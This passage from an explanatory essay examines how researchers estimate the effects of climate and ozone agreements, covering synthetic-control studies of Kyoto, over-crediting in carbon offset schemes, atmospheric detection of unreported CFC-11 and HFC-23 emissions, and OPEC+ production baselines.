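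Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, argued that this is what had gone wrong. Emissions in uncapped countries, many of them developing fast, had been pulling away well before 1997. They used the synthetic control method instead, which builds a separate comparison for each country from a weighted mix of places without caps:

Synthetic emissions in year t = w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + … + wₙYₙₜ

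Each Y is the emissions of one uncapped place, and the weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. The computer sets the weights so that the weighted mix matches the real country as closely as possible before the treaty, in emissions and in characteristics such as income. The weights then stay fixed, and any later gap in emissions between the real country and the mix is the estimated effect.

Suppose a country's emissions rose from 100 to 104 before the treaty, while place A's rose from 100 to 102 and place B's from 100 to 110. A mix of 75 percent A and 25 percent B, the country's synthetic version, also rises from 100 to 104. If A later reaches 104 and B reaches 120, the synthetic version reaches 108. If the country's actual emissions are then 105, they are 3 below those of its synthetic version.

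Researchers test whether a gap could be due to chance by running the same calculation on places without caps, as if they had them. Almer and Winkler compared each capped country with the 19 of these placebos that had the best fit before the treaty. They counted a result as significant only if the capped country's gap, relative to its earlier fitting error, was the largest of the 20, which would happen by chance one time in 20.

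Almer and Winkler studied 15 western countries up to 2010. They ran the analysis twice, building the comparison from uncapped countries in one version and from American states in the other. The states are rich and industrialised, and they had no caps because the United States never ratified the protocol. In both versions, Almer and Winkler found almost no sign that emissions had been reduced. The only significant reduction was in Belgium in 2005, in the version using states. Their 2017 article, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, likewise reports "very little evidence" of an effect.

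### Why the estimates disagree

Almer and Winkler suspected that some of the emission reductions earlier studies attributed to the protocol were due to the fall of communism. To check, they used their method to estimate the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland's emissions. By 2000, Poland's emissions were below those of its synthetic version by 42 percent of their 1989 level when the synthetic version was built from American states, and by 63 percent when it was built from countries. If a sample includes several countries like Poland and doesn't fully correct for this, the protocol's estimated effect will include reductions caused by the collapse, such as those from steelworks closing.

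That is a good reason to doubt the 7 to 10 percent. It is a weaker reason to believe in zero, because Almer and Winkler's own estimates vary enormously with the choice of comparison:

| Emissions in 2008 relative to the synthetic country | Built from uncapped countries | Built from US states |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | +45% | −1% |
| France | +42% | 0% |
| Japan | +13% | −2% |
| Canada | +3% | +13% |
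| Norway | +21% | +32% |
| Portugal | −17% | +2% |

The estimate that the Kyoto Protocol raised British emissions by 45 percent is implausible. The synthetic Britain used for comparison was more than half Singapore in one version and mostly Delaware in the other, while synthetic Portugal was entirely Nevada. Leaving out Delaware and Nevada barely changed the overall finding, but even before ratification the synthetic countries often matched actual emissions only loosely. In the version using countries, the typical error in those earlier years was above 7 percent for all but Canada, Japan and Portugal, which would make a real reduction of 7 percent hard to detect.

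Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a newer variant, generalized synthetic control. It estimates shared influences on countries, such as recessions or fuel prices, and how strongly each country responds to them, then uses both to predict a "No-Kyoto" path. It also averages over many capped countries, so errors for single countries can partly cancel. Climate Foresight's interview with Maamoun, *Yes, it was a success*, reports emissions about 7 percent below that path. The method is better suited to finding a modest average effect, but it still relies on uncapped countries to show what capped countries would have emitted without Kyoto. Many uncapped countries earned money from Kyoto's project credits, so the protocol may have affected their emissions too.

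All these studies also measure domestic emissions, but the protocol allowed a country to meet its cap by buying permits. The domestic emissions of a country that did so would show no effect, even if the money had paid for real cuts elsewhere. Comparisons between countries also cannot detect an influence that reached all of them, such as greater public concern about the climate. Almer and Winkler note that measuring this would take a second Earth without the protocol.

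An effect of a few percent seems most plausible, partly because a study of one specific policy found an effect of similar size. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, compared industries inside and outside the EU's trading system, again with synthetic controls. They estimated that the system cut emissions by 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8 percent, between 2008 and 2016. Kyoto may not have caused this reduction. The EU approved the system in 2003, when it was still unclear whether the protocol would take effect, and European governments might have built it anyway.

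## Carbon credits and baselines that cannot be observed, from 2001

Unlike the Kyoto caps, the credits that countries bought from projects abroad required an estimate of what would have happened without each project. The main source of these credits was the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), for which governments agreed detailed rules in 2001. A company in a developing country, where emissions were not capped, could earn one credit for each tonne of emissions its project avoided. A capped country or company could then buy the credit and emit one more tonne. Total emissions stayed the same if the project really avoided a tonne, but rose by a tonne if the project would have gone ahead anyway, and no national account showed the increase.

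### Calculating a credit

The basic formula is

Credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

Leakage is an increase in emissions that the project causes elsewhere, for example when farmers who are kept out of one forest clear another. Suppose a village's old cooking stoves would have emitted 1,000 tonnes a year, its new ones emit 600, and leakage is 50. The project earns 350 credits. An auditor can check the 600 by measuring fuel, but the 1,000 is a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the project, and cannot be observed. If the developer sets the baseline at 1,200, the project earns 550 credits, so overstating the baseline by 20 percent increases the credits by 57 percent.

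A project must also be additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the money from credits. Under the CDM's standard test, the developer first lists realistic alternatives to the project that would comply with local law. The developer then shows either that the project would not be profitable enough without credits or that some other barrier, such as a lack of trained staff, would prevent it. Finally, the developer checks whether similar projects are already common in the region without credits.

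The profitability test depends heavily on forecasts, and few outsiders could tell whether a developer's forecast is honest. Take a wind farm that costs $100 million and must return 8 percent a year to attract investors. If the developer forecasts earnings of $10.5 million a year for 20 years, the return is about 8.4 percent and the project doesn't need credits. If the developer forecasts $10 million a year, the return is about 7.7 percent and the project passes as additional.

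The developer writes the baseline, using a method from an approved list, and hires the auditor who checks it. The CDM's Executive Board, elected by governments, then decides whether to register the project and issue credits. *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016), a study led by Germany's Öko-Institut, considered it an inherent weakness of crediting that developers know much more about their projects than regulators do.

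### Why the buyer doesn't object

Buyers of carbon credits have less reason to check the quantity than buyers of coal do. They mostly need the certificate, which counts for one tonne whether or not anyone avoided a tonne of emissions.

Suppose a project costs $1 million and really avoids 100,000 tonnes of emissions. With an accurate baseline, the developer must charge $10 a credit to break even. With an inflated baseline that yields 400,000 credits, the developer can charge $5 and make a profit of $1 million, while the buyer pays half as much per credit. Both are better off, but the extra 300,000 tonnes harm people who have no part in the sale.

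The people who might object on their behalf often have similar incentives. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes the voluntary market, where companies buy credits to support claims about their climate record. The organisations that certify projects there typically collect a fee for each credit. Developers hire the auditors, and competition for this work can lead to shorter audits by less experienced staff.

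Buyers in that market do risk embarrassment. A German court barred Apple from advertising a watch as carbon neutral on the basis of credits from eucalyptus plantations in Paraguay. A government that used CDM credits to meet its Kyoto cap faced less of this risk, because a credit counted once the board had issued it.

### A waste gas worth more than the product

Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant whose output the Montreal Protocol limits, also produce HFC-23, an unwanted gas. Under the CDM's rules, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it burned instead of releasing. According to River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*, buyers paid around $140,000 to have each tonne destroyed, about 70 times what incineration cost. Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the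 EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010) put the profits from these credits at up to five times those from selling HCFC-22.

These projects easily passed the additionality test, because without credits or a legal requirement a factory had no reason to burn the gas. But a factory could earn more credits by producing more of the gas. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 with a waste rate of 1.5 percent. It burns 150 tonnes of HFC-23 and sells the credits for about $21 million. At a waste rate of 3 percent, it sells $42 million of credits and pays only about $300,000 more for incineration. The extra 150 tonnes of gas never reach the air, but their credits let buyers emit another 1.76 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

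The rules limited how much HCFC-22 output could count towards credits. EIA (2010) reported that yearly output at several plants matched the eligible amount, though it had been lower or more variable before the credits began. Schneider (2011) found in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. He examined 19 projects, but the clearest comparison comes from the two that had periods when they could not claim credits. Even with only two plants, this is good evidence, because each was compared with itself and the main change was the reward. The World Bank, which had invested in these credits, defended the method.

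The output limit also left some real reductions without credits, because plants received none for burning HFC-23 from production above it. Those reductions may have made up for part of the excess credits.

Carbon Market Watch (2011) reports that a UN panel investigated the method and confirmed that it had major loopholes. The board suspended the method in 2010 and later adopted a revised one. Most plants never used the new version, because demand for credits had dried up and the plants had stopped issuing them.

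Calel (2011), in a comment also called *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argued that a better baseline would not solve the problem. A hypothetical factory would emit 100 tonnes without an incinerator and 10 with one, and is worth building only if it earns credits. If nobody builds it, the investor's money goes into something that emits 5 tonnes. The board would like to deter the investor by refusing credits. But once the factory is running, it will emit 100 tonnes if the board refuses and 10 if the board approves, so the board approves. The investor expects this and builds the factory.

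The model counts only the factory's own emissions. If buyers use the 90 credits to emit 90 tonnes more, the total is back to 100, and a board that took this into account would gain nothing by giving in. The real board did eventually suspend the method. Still, Calel prefers an alternative that Schneider had also suggested, and it looks better than crediting for this gas. An international fund could pay directly for the incinerators, at a small fraction of what the credits cost. The fund would still have to confirm that factories were running them, and scientists can test such claims by measuring HFC-23 in the atmosphere.

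Similar problems arose under Joint Implementation, Kyoto's scheme for projects in countries with emissions caps. The host government had to give up one of its own permits for each credit, which should have made it careful about false credits. Russia had surplus permits ("hot air"), so it had little reason to care. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) studied Russian plants that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another powerful greenhouse gas. According to the summary of their results in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024), the plants' waste gas rose abruptly when producing more of it could earn more credits. The increase was moderate for HFC-23, but SF6 waste reached up to 85 times the IPCC's standard values.

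### Wind farms, stoves and American forests

Cames and colleagues assessed for the European Commission how well the CDM's rules had worked for different types of project. They judged 85 percent of the projects unlikely to have produced cuts that were both additional and correctly calculated, and only 2 percent highly likely to have done so. The doubts were greatest for wind and hydroelectric plants, according to *Clean Development Mechanism*, a summary by INFRAS, one of the institutes involved. The industry association IETA (2017) replied that the scheme's benefits had far outweighed its shortcomings and that it had steadily improved. Both claims could be true, but a credit for a cut that would have happened anyway still does not represent an additional tonne of reductions.

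For wind power, researchers could compare credited projects with uncredited ones. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) used data on the sites and characteristics of more than 1,000 Indian wind farms to find credited farms that were clearly better investments than farms built without credits. If a company was willing to build on a less windy site, farther from an electrical substation, without credits, then somebody would very probably have built the better farm without them too. Such farms received at least 52 percent of the approved credits, a minimum because the method finds only the obvious cases.

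The London School of Economics, where some of these researchers worked, applied that rate to the whole CDM and estimated that it might have added 6.1 billion tonnes of emissions. That seems too high for emissions already added, because Probst and colleagues put all the credits ever issued by Kyoto's two project schemes at 3.3 billion, and 52 percent of that is 1.7 billion. There is also no particular reason to expect landfills or chemical plants to have the same rate as Indian wind farms.

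Probst and colleagues brought together 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects and compared the cuts that those studies had estimated with the credits issued.

| Type of project | Main evidence | Credits backed by real cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power, China | 1,494 credited farms compared with uncredited ones | 0% |
| Forest management, United States | 106 projects compared with similar land | 0% |
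| Efficient cooking stoves | 52 projects | 11% |
| SF6 destruction | Russian plants | 16% |
| Avoided deforestation | 48 projects | 25% |
| HFC-23 destruction | Two CDM plants and Russian plants | 68% |

These projects had received 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued worldwide, and 812 million of them probably did not represent real cuts. The share that did, about 16 percent, depends on which types of project researchers had studied. For the first two rows, Probst and colleagues entered zero because the studies found no statistically significant effect, although the studies could have missed a small one. Several members of the team had also written studies that the review includes. But even if half of the zero-rated credits were real, most of the 972 million would probably still not represent real cuts. The team also left out some problems that could lower the share further,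 such as forests that burn down after the credits are sold.

HFC-23 projects have the best score, although they are the most notorious. A factory that inflates its output of waste gas still burns a lot of gas that it would otherwise have released, whereas a wind farm that would have been built anyway produces no extra cut in emissions.

The American forest projects show how credits can exceed real cuts even when nobody inflates a figure. Their baseline was often the average carbon per hectare for that type of forest in the region. If the average is 100 tonnes and an owner already has 130, the owner can earn credits for 30 tonnes a hectare without changing anything. These owners are the most likely to sign up, so a baseline that is accurate for the region may be wrong for those who join. Economists call this problem adverse selection.

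Researchers in India were able to test efficient stoves experimentally by giving them to 96 households chosen at random from 187. They found no significant difference in how much wood the two groups burned. About 40 percent of the households with a new stove also kept using the old one. A later study of 51 stove projects found that over-crediting was lowest under a method that meters the stoves or their fuel instead of relying on occasional surveys.

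### Finding a comparison forest

REDD+ projects, which protect tropical forests from clearance, were not eligible for the CDM, partly because of doubts about their baselines. They sell credits on the voluntary market, and the American non-profit Verra certifies many of the credits. In the first generation of projects, a developer chose a reference area, measured how fast it had lost forest, and used a model to forecast losses in the project area. The developer later subtracted the project's actual loss from the forecast and multiplied the difference by the carbon in each hectare.

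Researchers have instead looked at what happened to similar, unprotected forest during the same years. Suppose a developer forecasts that 100,000 hectares of forest would lose 1,000 hectares a year without the project. With the project, the forest loses 300, so the developer claims to have saved 700. If similar forest elsewhere loses 400 hectares per 100,000 in the same year, the project has saved 100, and the developer has claimed seven times that amount.

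The hard part is deciding what counts as similar. West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, drew circles the size of each project at random places in the same country and used them to build a synthetic control for each project, as Almer and Winkler had done for countries under the Kyoto Protocol. A team led by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño matched each 30-metre square inside a project with one outside that was similar in features such as slope, remoteness and past forest loss.

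West and colleagues studied 24 projects in six countries and found that most had not significantly reduced deforestation. Their figures imply that about 6 percent of the claimed credits were real. For 26 projects that both West's and Guizar-Coutiño's teams assessed, Probst and colleagues calculate that 10.5 percent of the credits were real by West's estimates and 18.5 percent by Guizar-Coutiño's. Both sets of estimates imply that there were far too many credits, but their correlation was only 0.4, so they often differ on which projects had too many.

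### The dispute over the forest studies

In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) called for West's 2023 paper to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one sat on an advisory group at Verra, but their arguments still deserve attention.

They began with the satellite data. If a site of area A has really lost D hectares, the data show a loss of

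R(d) × D + R(f) × (A − D)

where R(d) is the share of real deforestation that the satellite detects and R(f) is the share of intact forest that it wrongly marks as cleared. For two sites of the same size with the same error rates, it follows that

Measured difference = (R(d) − R(f)) × true difference

In the drier parts of Africa, a field study put the two rates at 0.19 and 0.08, so a project that saved 1,000 hectares would appear to have saved only 110. In wet tropical forest, the rates are 0.83 and 0.002, so the same project would appear to have saved 828 hectares.

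Mitchard and colleagues also found poor matches. One project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was in dense rainforest, while three of its four comparison sites were mostly savanna and the fourth was over 600 km away. The project aimed to stop logging in a concession that covered its whole area, but none of the comparison sites were in a logging concession. The results were also unstable. When they removed one filter from the matching procedure, seven projects switched between success and failure. One in Colombia went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its comparison to 2,500 hectares more.

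They identified two calculation errors too, but correcting these raises the share of real credits only from 6.1 to 9.8 percent.

The certifier Verra also objected that journalists had compared researchers' findings with developers' predictions, even though it issues credits for reductions that projects have actually delivered. This is a fair point about which total to use, but Verra's "actual" reductions were the gap between observed forest loss and a forecast baseline, so checking the observed loss does not make the baseline right. The developer Permian Global, in its *Response to West et al. (2023)*, pointed out that nobody had shown synthetic controls to be more accurate than the projects' own methods.

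West and colleagues (2025) accept that results can change with the choice of method and that no single method is definitive. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller answer by combining six evaluations covering 44 projects. Deforestation was lower in 36 of the projects than in their comparison areas. But in total, the 44 projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95 percent confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). Without the nine largest issuers, the ratio fell to about 4. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, had claimed too little.

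Swinfield and colleagues tested the satellite objection by measuring forest loss inside 36 projects with a European dataset. The median loss was 0.26 percent a year, compared with 0.17 percent in the projects' own maps, so that dataset doesn't seem to miss deforestation that developers see. This is only a partial reply to Mitchard and colleagues, who criticised a different dataset. Developers also rarely published figures for their reference areas, so nobody could run the same test there.

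They then looked for the source of the excess in 17 projects with enough data. The reference areas were easier to reach than the projects and had less forest to begin with, both signs of greater pressure to clear land. These areas lost forest about 1.7 times as fast as the matched comparison areas, but with so few projects the difference was not statistically significant. The forecasting models seem to have contributed even more to the excess. For most projects, another approved method, or the same method with different settings, could have produced a more believable baseline.

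Mitchard and colleagues seem right that West's 2023 estimates are too fragile to condemn a particular project, but it is much harder to blame one team's errors for the overall pattern. A further study of 52 projects, which the German biodiversity research centre iDiv helped produce in 2025, estimated that about 35 million of up to 228 million credits represented real emissions cuts.

### Regional averages and observed comparisons

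Certifiers are now replacing the old forest baselines with ones for whole regions or countries. The new baseline is the region's average yearly deforestation over the previous five or six years. Independent specialists calculate it, so developers can no longer choose a convenient reference area. West and colleagues (2023) favoured this approach partly because it should stop private projects from taking credit for a government's efforts to protect forests.

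A baseline based on a regional average is still a forecast. If a region has been losing 1 percent of its forest a year and falling beef prices reduce that to 0.6 percent, a programme that did nothing would earn credits for the difference. Swinfield and colleagues report that deforestation in regions without such programmes has differed from the forecast by as much as 100 percent. These errors would tend to cancel out if regions joined at random, but a government has more reason to join if it expects deforestation to fall. A government that expects to join soon may also allow extra clearing first to raise its baseline, much as some countries had reason to import more HFCs in their baseline years. Within a region, a model may still determine each project's share of the baseline.

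The alternative is to wait and calculate the baseline from comparison areas observed during the project. Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*, tested this on 27 tropical forest areas that resembled REDD+ sites but had no project. The counterfactual for these placebo areas is known because it is the deforestation that actually occurred. The team pretended that a project had started in each area in 2011, then estimated deforestation over the next ten years in four ways.

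| Basis of the estimate | Average error, percentage points a year | Fit (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| The area's own previous decade | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Similar forest in the region, previous decade | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Matched forest, ten years earlier | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Matched forest, same years | 0.48 | 0.85 |

Comparison with matched forest in the same years worked best because a new road policy or a change in crop prices affects both sides. This result partly answers Permian Global, but Rau and colleagues tested small matched squares rather than synthetic controls. Some of the researchers also help to develop the method that performed best.

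All three forecasts were too low on average, so an honest developer using them would have received too few credits. But the forecasts in real projects were mostly far too high. Developers' choices appear to have determined the direction of the errors.

Even the best method is not very precise for a single forest. In the 17 projects that Swinfield and colleagues examined closely, the median saving was about 0.18 percentage points a year, well below the average error of 0.48. The method also overestimated deforestation by 0.30 points on average. Buying credits from many projects can reduce the random part of the error but not this bias, which the method's designers would have to correct or subtract before credits are issued.

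A good estimate therefore requires many similar places or households outside the scheme, observations of them over the same period, and a project effect that is large compared with the ordinary variation between them. It also helps if the participants didn't select themselves, as in the Indian stove experiment. A single steelworks or national policy may have no suitable comparison, however good the data.

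Waiting for observed results doesn't have to delay the credits, because auditors already measure forest loss after it happens. But developers can't tell investors in advance how many credits to expect, and some developers need money years before the first sale. The UK's Woodland Carbon Code offers landowners a choice between credits based on a forecast and more valuable ones that they receive only after verification. Certifiers have also begun to use observed comparisons for tree planting and forest management. With either kind of baseline, Swinfield and colleagues expect projects to receive far fewer credits, so each credit would have to sell for more to cover the cost of protecting the forest.

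## Checking reported figures against independent estimates, from 2007

Outsiders can test some of a government's reported figures without its cooperation. They can sample the air for gases that factories release and count the tankers that carry a country's oil exports, though nobody can observe how much forest would have been lost without a carbon project. The best-known such test involved CFC-11, which the Montreal Protocol had banned.

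### CFC-11 after the ban

Countries had agreed to stop making CFC-11 by 2010, and they had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam insulation still leaked the gas, but there was less left to leak each year, so scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster and faster. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that the decline measured at remote stations had instead slowed, from 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012 to 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

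Emissions follow from a balance much like the one nuclear inspectors draw up for a plant:

Emissions = amount destroyed in the air − fall in the total amount

Montzka and colleagues estimated that actual CFC-11 emissions rose from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 with an uncertainty of 5,000. Emissions can be worked out from how fast the total in the air falls. The air held roughly 5.75 million tonnes in those years, and if one part in 57.5 breaks down each year, 100,000 tonnes are destroyed. A fall of only 46,000 tonnes in a year therefore means that 54,000 were released, and a fall of 33,000 means that 67,000 were.

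The least certain part of the calculation is the amount destroyed. CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, so if winds carry less of it there for a few years, its concentration falls more slowly even if emissions haven't risen. In the example, a 5 percent drop in destruction would look like 5,000 tonnes of new emissions. Montzka and colleagues tested this with three-dimensional models of the atmosphere and concluded that changes in circulation might explain as much as half of the apparent increase, but not all of it.

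Two other observations pointed to a real source. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by half, and the models reproduced this only when emissions rose. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn samples with more CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial gases typical of eastern Asia, a pattern absent before 2013.

Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it. Foams and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008, and demolition crews might have been releasing it. But to match the measurements, the share leaking each year would have had to double over 15 years, which seemed improbable. American emissions were also falling, although the United States had many old buildings.

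### From air samples to a region

Remote stations are good for estimating world totals because the air that reaches them is well mixed. To find a source, scientists need a station close enough to catch its plume before it spreads out. One such station, at Gosan on an island off South Korea, began measuring these gases continuously in 2007.

A computer model uses weather records to calculate where the air in each sample had been over the previous days or weeks, and how much one tonne released in each region would have added to the reading. The scientists subtract the background concentration and look for the emissions that best explain the rest.

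Take two regions, A and B, whose emissions are a and b thousand tonnes a year. On Monday the wind blows mostly from A, so each thousand tonnes from A adds 2 units to the reading and each thousand from B adds 0.5. On Tuesday the figures are 0.5 and 1. The station records 13 units above background on Monday and 5 on Tuesday:

2a + 0.5b = 13

0.5a + b = 5

The solution is 6,000 tonnes for A and 2,000 for B. If the model has overestimated Monday's wind from A, and the first coefficient should be 1.6, the solution changes to about 7,800 and 1,100. This 20 percent reduction in one coefficient raises A's estimate by 30 percent and nearly halves B's. A third region that was never upwind would have a coefficient of zero in both equations, so any amount of emissions from it would fit the measurements.

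Real calculations cover many more regions and use thousands of readings, which average out some of the errors. They usually start from a prior estimate, such as an inventory, and adjust it as far as the readings justify. For regions whose emissions barely affect the station's readings, the result stays close to the prior estimate, so agreement between the two is very weak evidence that the prior estimate is correct.

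In 2019, Matt Rigby and colleagues used this method on data from Gosan and from Hateruma, a Japanese island. They described the work for general readers in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. They found that eastern China emitted around 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than before the rise, with most of the increase coming from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, or possibly more.

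The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* says the group's staff had already gone to China right after the 2018 paper and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by foam makers, mostly in the same area. The Conversation (2019) reported that the Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants, and Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* describes a wider crackdown.

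Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021) puts the region's emissions at 5,000 tonnes in 2019, back to their level before 2013. Global emissions that year were close to their 2008–2012 average, and eastern China accounted for about 60 percent of the fall, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*. The drop came so soon after the publicity and the plant closures that they probably caused it.

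Nobody has found where the rest of the increase came from. The treaty limits production, but the measurements can't show how much CFC-11 the illegal plants made. They detect only the gas that has escaped into the air, and most of what goes into foam stays there for years. A scientist quoted by the University of Bristol, where Rigby works, expected it to seep out over the coming decades.

### The HFC-23 gap

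HFC-23 is the waste gas from refrigerant factories whose destruction earned so many CDM credits. Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment has required countries that have joined it to destroy the gas "to the extent practicable". For 2024, they reported emissions of 1,003 tonnes. The latest estimate from air samples is 14,000 tonnes, give or take 1,000, according to *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which gives technical advice under the Montreal Protocol.

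Some of the difference is legitimate, since the reports cover only certain factories. The panel estimates that other known sources, such as the manufacture of non-stick plastics, release 500 to 2,500 tonnes a year. Other gases breaking down in the air may add as much as 200 tonnes. That leaves around 10,000 tonnes a year that the panel cannot explain. Each tonne warms the climate as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the unexplained emissions are equivalent to about 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

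| | Reported emissions, tonnes | Estimated from air samples, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2024 | 1,003 | 14,000 ± 1,000 |
| China, 2023 | 902 | 5,600 ± 700 (east only) |
| South Korea, 2023 | 0 | 230 ± 20 |
| North Korea, 2023 | 8 | 10 ± 10 |

The regional estimates come from *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024). The excess for eastern China is nearly seven times its standard uncertainty, so random error can't explain it. A separate team at a station in Guangzhou got a similar, though less precise, result. North Korea's report matches the atmospheric estimates most closely, and North Korea is the only party whose trade the others have restricted.

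The timing of the gap suggests that it may be linked to the end of payments for destroying HFC-23. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of estimate back to 1995 in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, a report by the treaty's science panel. Until 2014 the estimates differed by only 700 tonnes a year on average. For part of that period, buyers of CDM credits were paying factories to burn the gas, and auditors were checking that they did. The payments had ended by 2015. China then reported destroying 45 percent of its HFC-23 in 2015, 93 percent in 2016 and 99.8 percent by 2018, while measured emissions from the east of the country rose from 5,800 tonnes to about 8,000.

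Some factories must have kept their incinerators running after nobody was paying or checking, because global emissions in 2023 were about half what they would have been if all the HFC-23 from refrigerant production had escaped. Emissions had also fallen by 16 percent from their peak, mostly because of a decline in eastern China. But Adam and colleagues think that destruction must be lower than reported if these factories are still the main source. That seems the most likely explanation, since the technical panel has searched for two more years and found no other source of the right size.

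The emissions are harder to locate than those of CFC-11 were. Air samples link only 43 percent of the 2023 emissions to any region, so the origin of about 8,100 tonnes is unknown. No station can check the figures from India or Russia. India reports zero emissions from five factories. For 2021, Russia reported zero to the ozone treaty but 1,100 tonnes to the climate convention. The technical panel notes that some countries leave destruction out of their climate reports, which might explain such a difference.

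Yet the amounts reported by the unmonitored countries are too small to explain the gap. Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States together reported generating about 1,700 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, about 7 percent of the total reported by all countries. Even if they had released all of it, about 6,400 tonnes would still have no known origin. Either somebody is generating much more than they report, or the gas is coming from parts of China that measurements at Gosan don't cover, or there is a source that nobody has thought of.

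Even a proven gap might not be a violation. Megumi Seki, who heads the treaty's secretariat, told Inside Climate News that the parties have never defined the phrase "to the extent practicable" (*A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*). Projects the treaty's fund pays for must keep HFC-23 emissions to 0.1 percent of the refrigerant they produce. World emissions in 2023 were 1.1 percent, but that limit doesn't bind everyone. With CFC-11, by contrast, investigators knew what to look for, because even one barrel of newly made gas was evidence of a crime.

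### National inventories, methane and coal

The same methods can test the inventories that governments submit under the climate convention. Montzka and colleagues (2025) estimated yearly HFC-23 emissions in north-western Europe at about 150 tonnes, compared with 20 in the national reports. Australia reported 55 tonnes for 2023, while atmospheric measurements suggested 25. Both errors are large relative to the reported figures, though tiny compared with the global gap. Australia's over-reporting made its record look worse, which suggests poor emission factors more than dishonesty.

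Fluorinated gases suit this kind of check because they have almost no natural sources. Methane is harder to check because it comes from wetlands as well as cattle, landfills and gas wells, and these sources are sometimes close together. Satellites detect methane by the sunlight it absorbs and are best at finding large leaks from single sites. A satellite measures a leak's rate only as it passes over, so estimating the total released also requires knowing how long the leak lasted. A leak of 10 tonnes an hour releases 20 tonnes in two hours but 87,600 tonnes in a year.

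Finding a leak also doesn't mean that anyone will fix it. The UN Environment Programme alerts governments and companies to leaks seen from space. In October 2025 it said that they were answering 12 percent of its alerts, up from 1 percent a year earlier. Satellite coverage can also end suddenly. The operators of MethaneSAT, a satellite built to measure whole oil and gas fields, lost contact with it in June 2025, little more than a year after launch.

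Carbon dioxide from fuel is even harder to separate from what forests and oceans absorb and release, so outsiders rely mainly on energy statistics, which can be badly wrong. In 2015, China's statistics bureau raised its figure for coal use in 2012 by about 600 million tonnes, or 17 percent, after an economic census found gaps in its data, especially for small companies. Satellite measurements did not prompt the correction, but there had been an earlier sign of the error, because the provinces' own energy figures had for years added up to more than the national total.

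### Oil quotas and disputed baselines

Oil producers have a more direct interest in their figures, because every barrel above the limit is money. OPEC+ is an alliance of the oil exporters' organisation OPEC with Russia and several other countries, and it limits output to support prices. Lawler, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *OPEC+ Adopts Plan for 2027 Baselines Ahead of July Output Hike Talks*, explain that baselines are the production levels from which members make cuts or increases. If everyone makes the same percentage cut, then

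Target = baseline × (1 − cut)

Iraq's government says that outside consultants have put its capacity at 4.92 million barrels a day, while its oil minister insists it is 5.2 million. Under a 10 percent cut, using the higher figure as the baseline would let Iraq pump 252,000 more barrels a day. At $70 a barrel, the extra oil would be worth $6.4 billion a year before costs.

OPEC monitors its members' production by averaging estimates from several outside firms, which it calls secondary sources, rather than relying on members' own figures. These firms track tankers, pipelines and refineries and talk to people in the industry. They find oil that a country burns at home harder to track than oil that leaves by sea.

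In October 2026, Iraq's limit was 4.431 million barrels a day. Iraq told OPEC that it had pumped 4.888 million, while the outside sources estimated 4.491 million, according to UA.News' *Iraq rejects OPEC+ assessment of its production capacity*. Iraq therefore reported exceeding its limit by 457,000 barrels a day, while the outside estimate put the excess at 60,000. Iraq may have had a reason to report the higher figure even though it showed a larger breach. It was arguing for a higher capacity figure at the time, and high output is evidence of high capacity.

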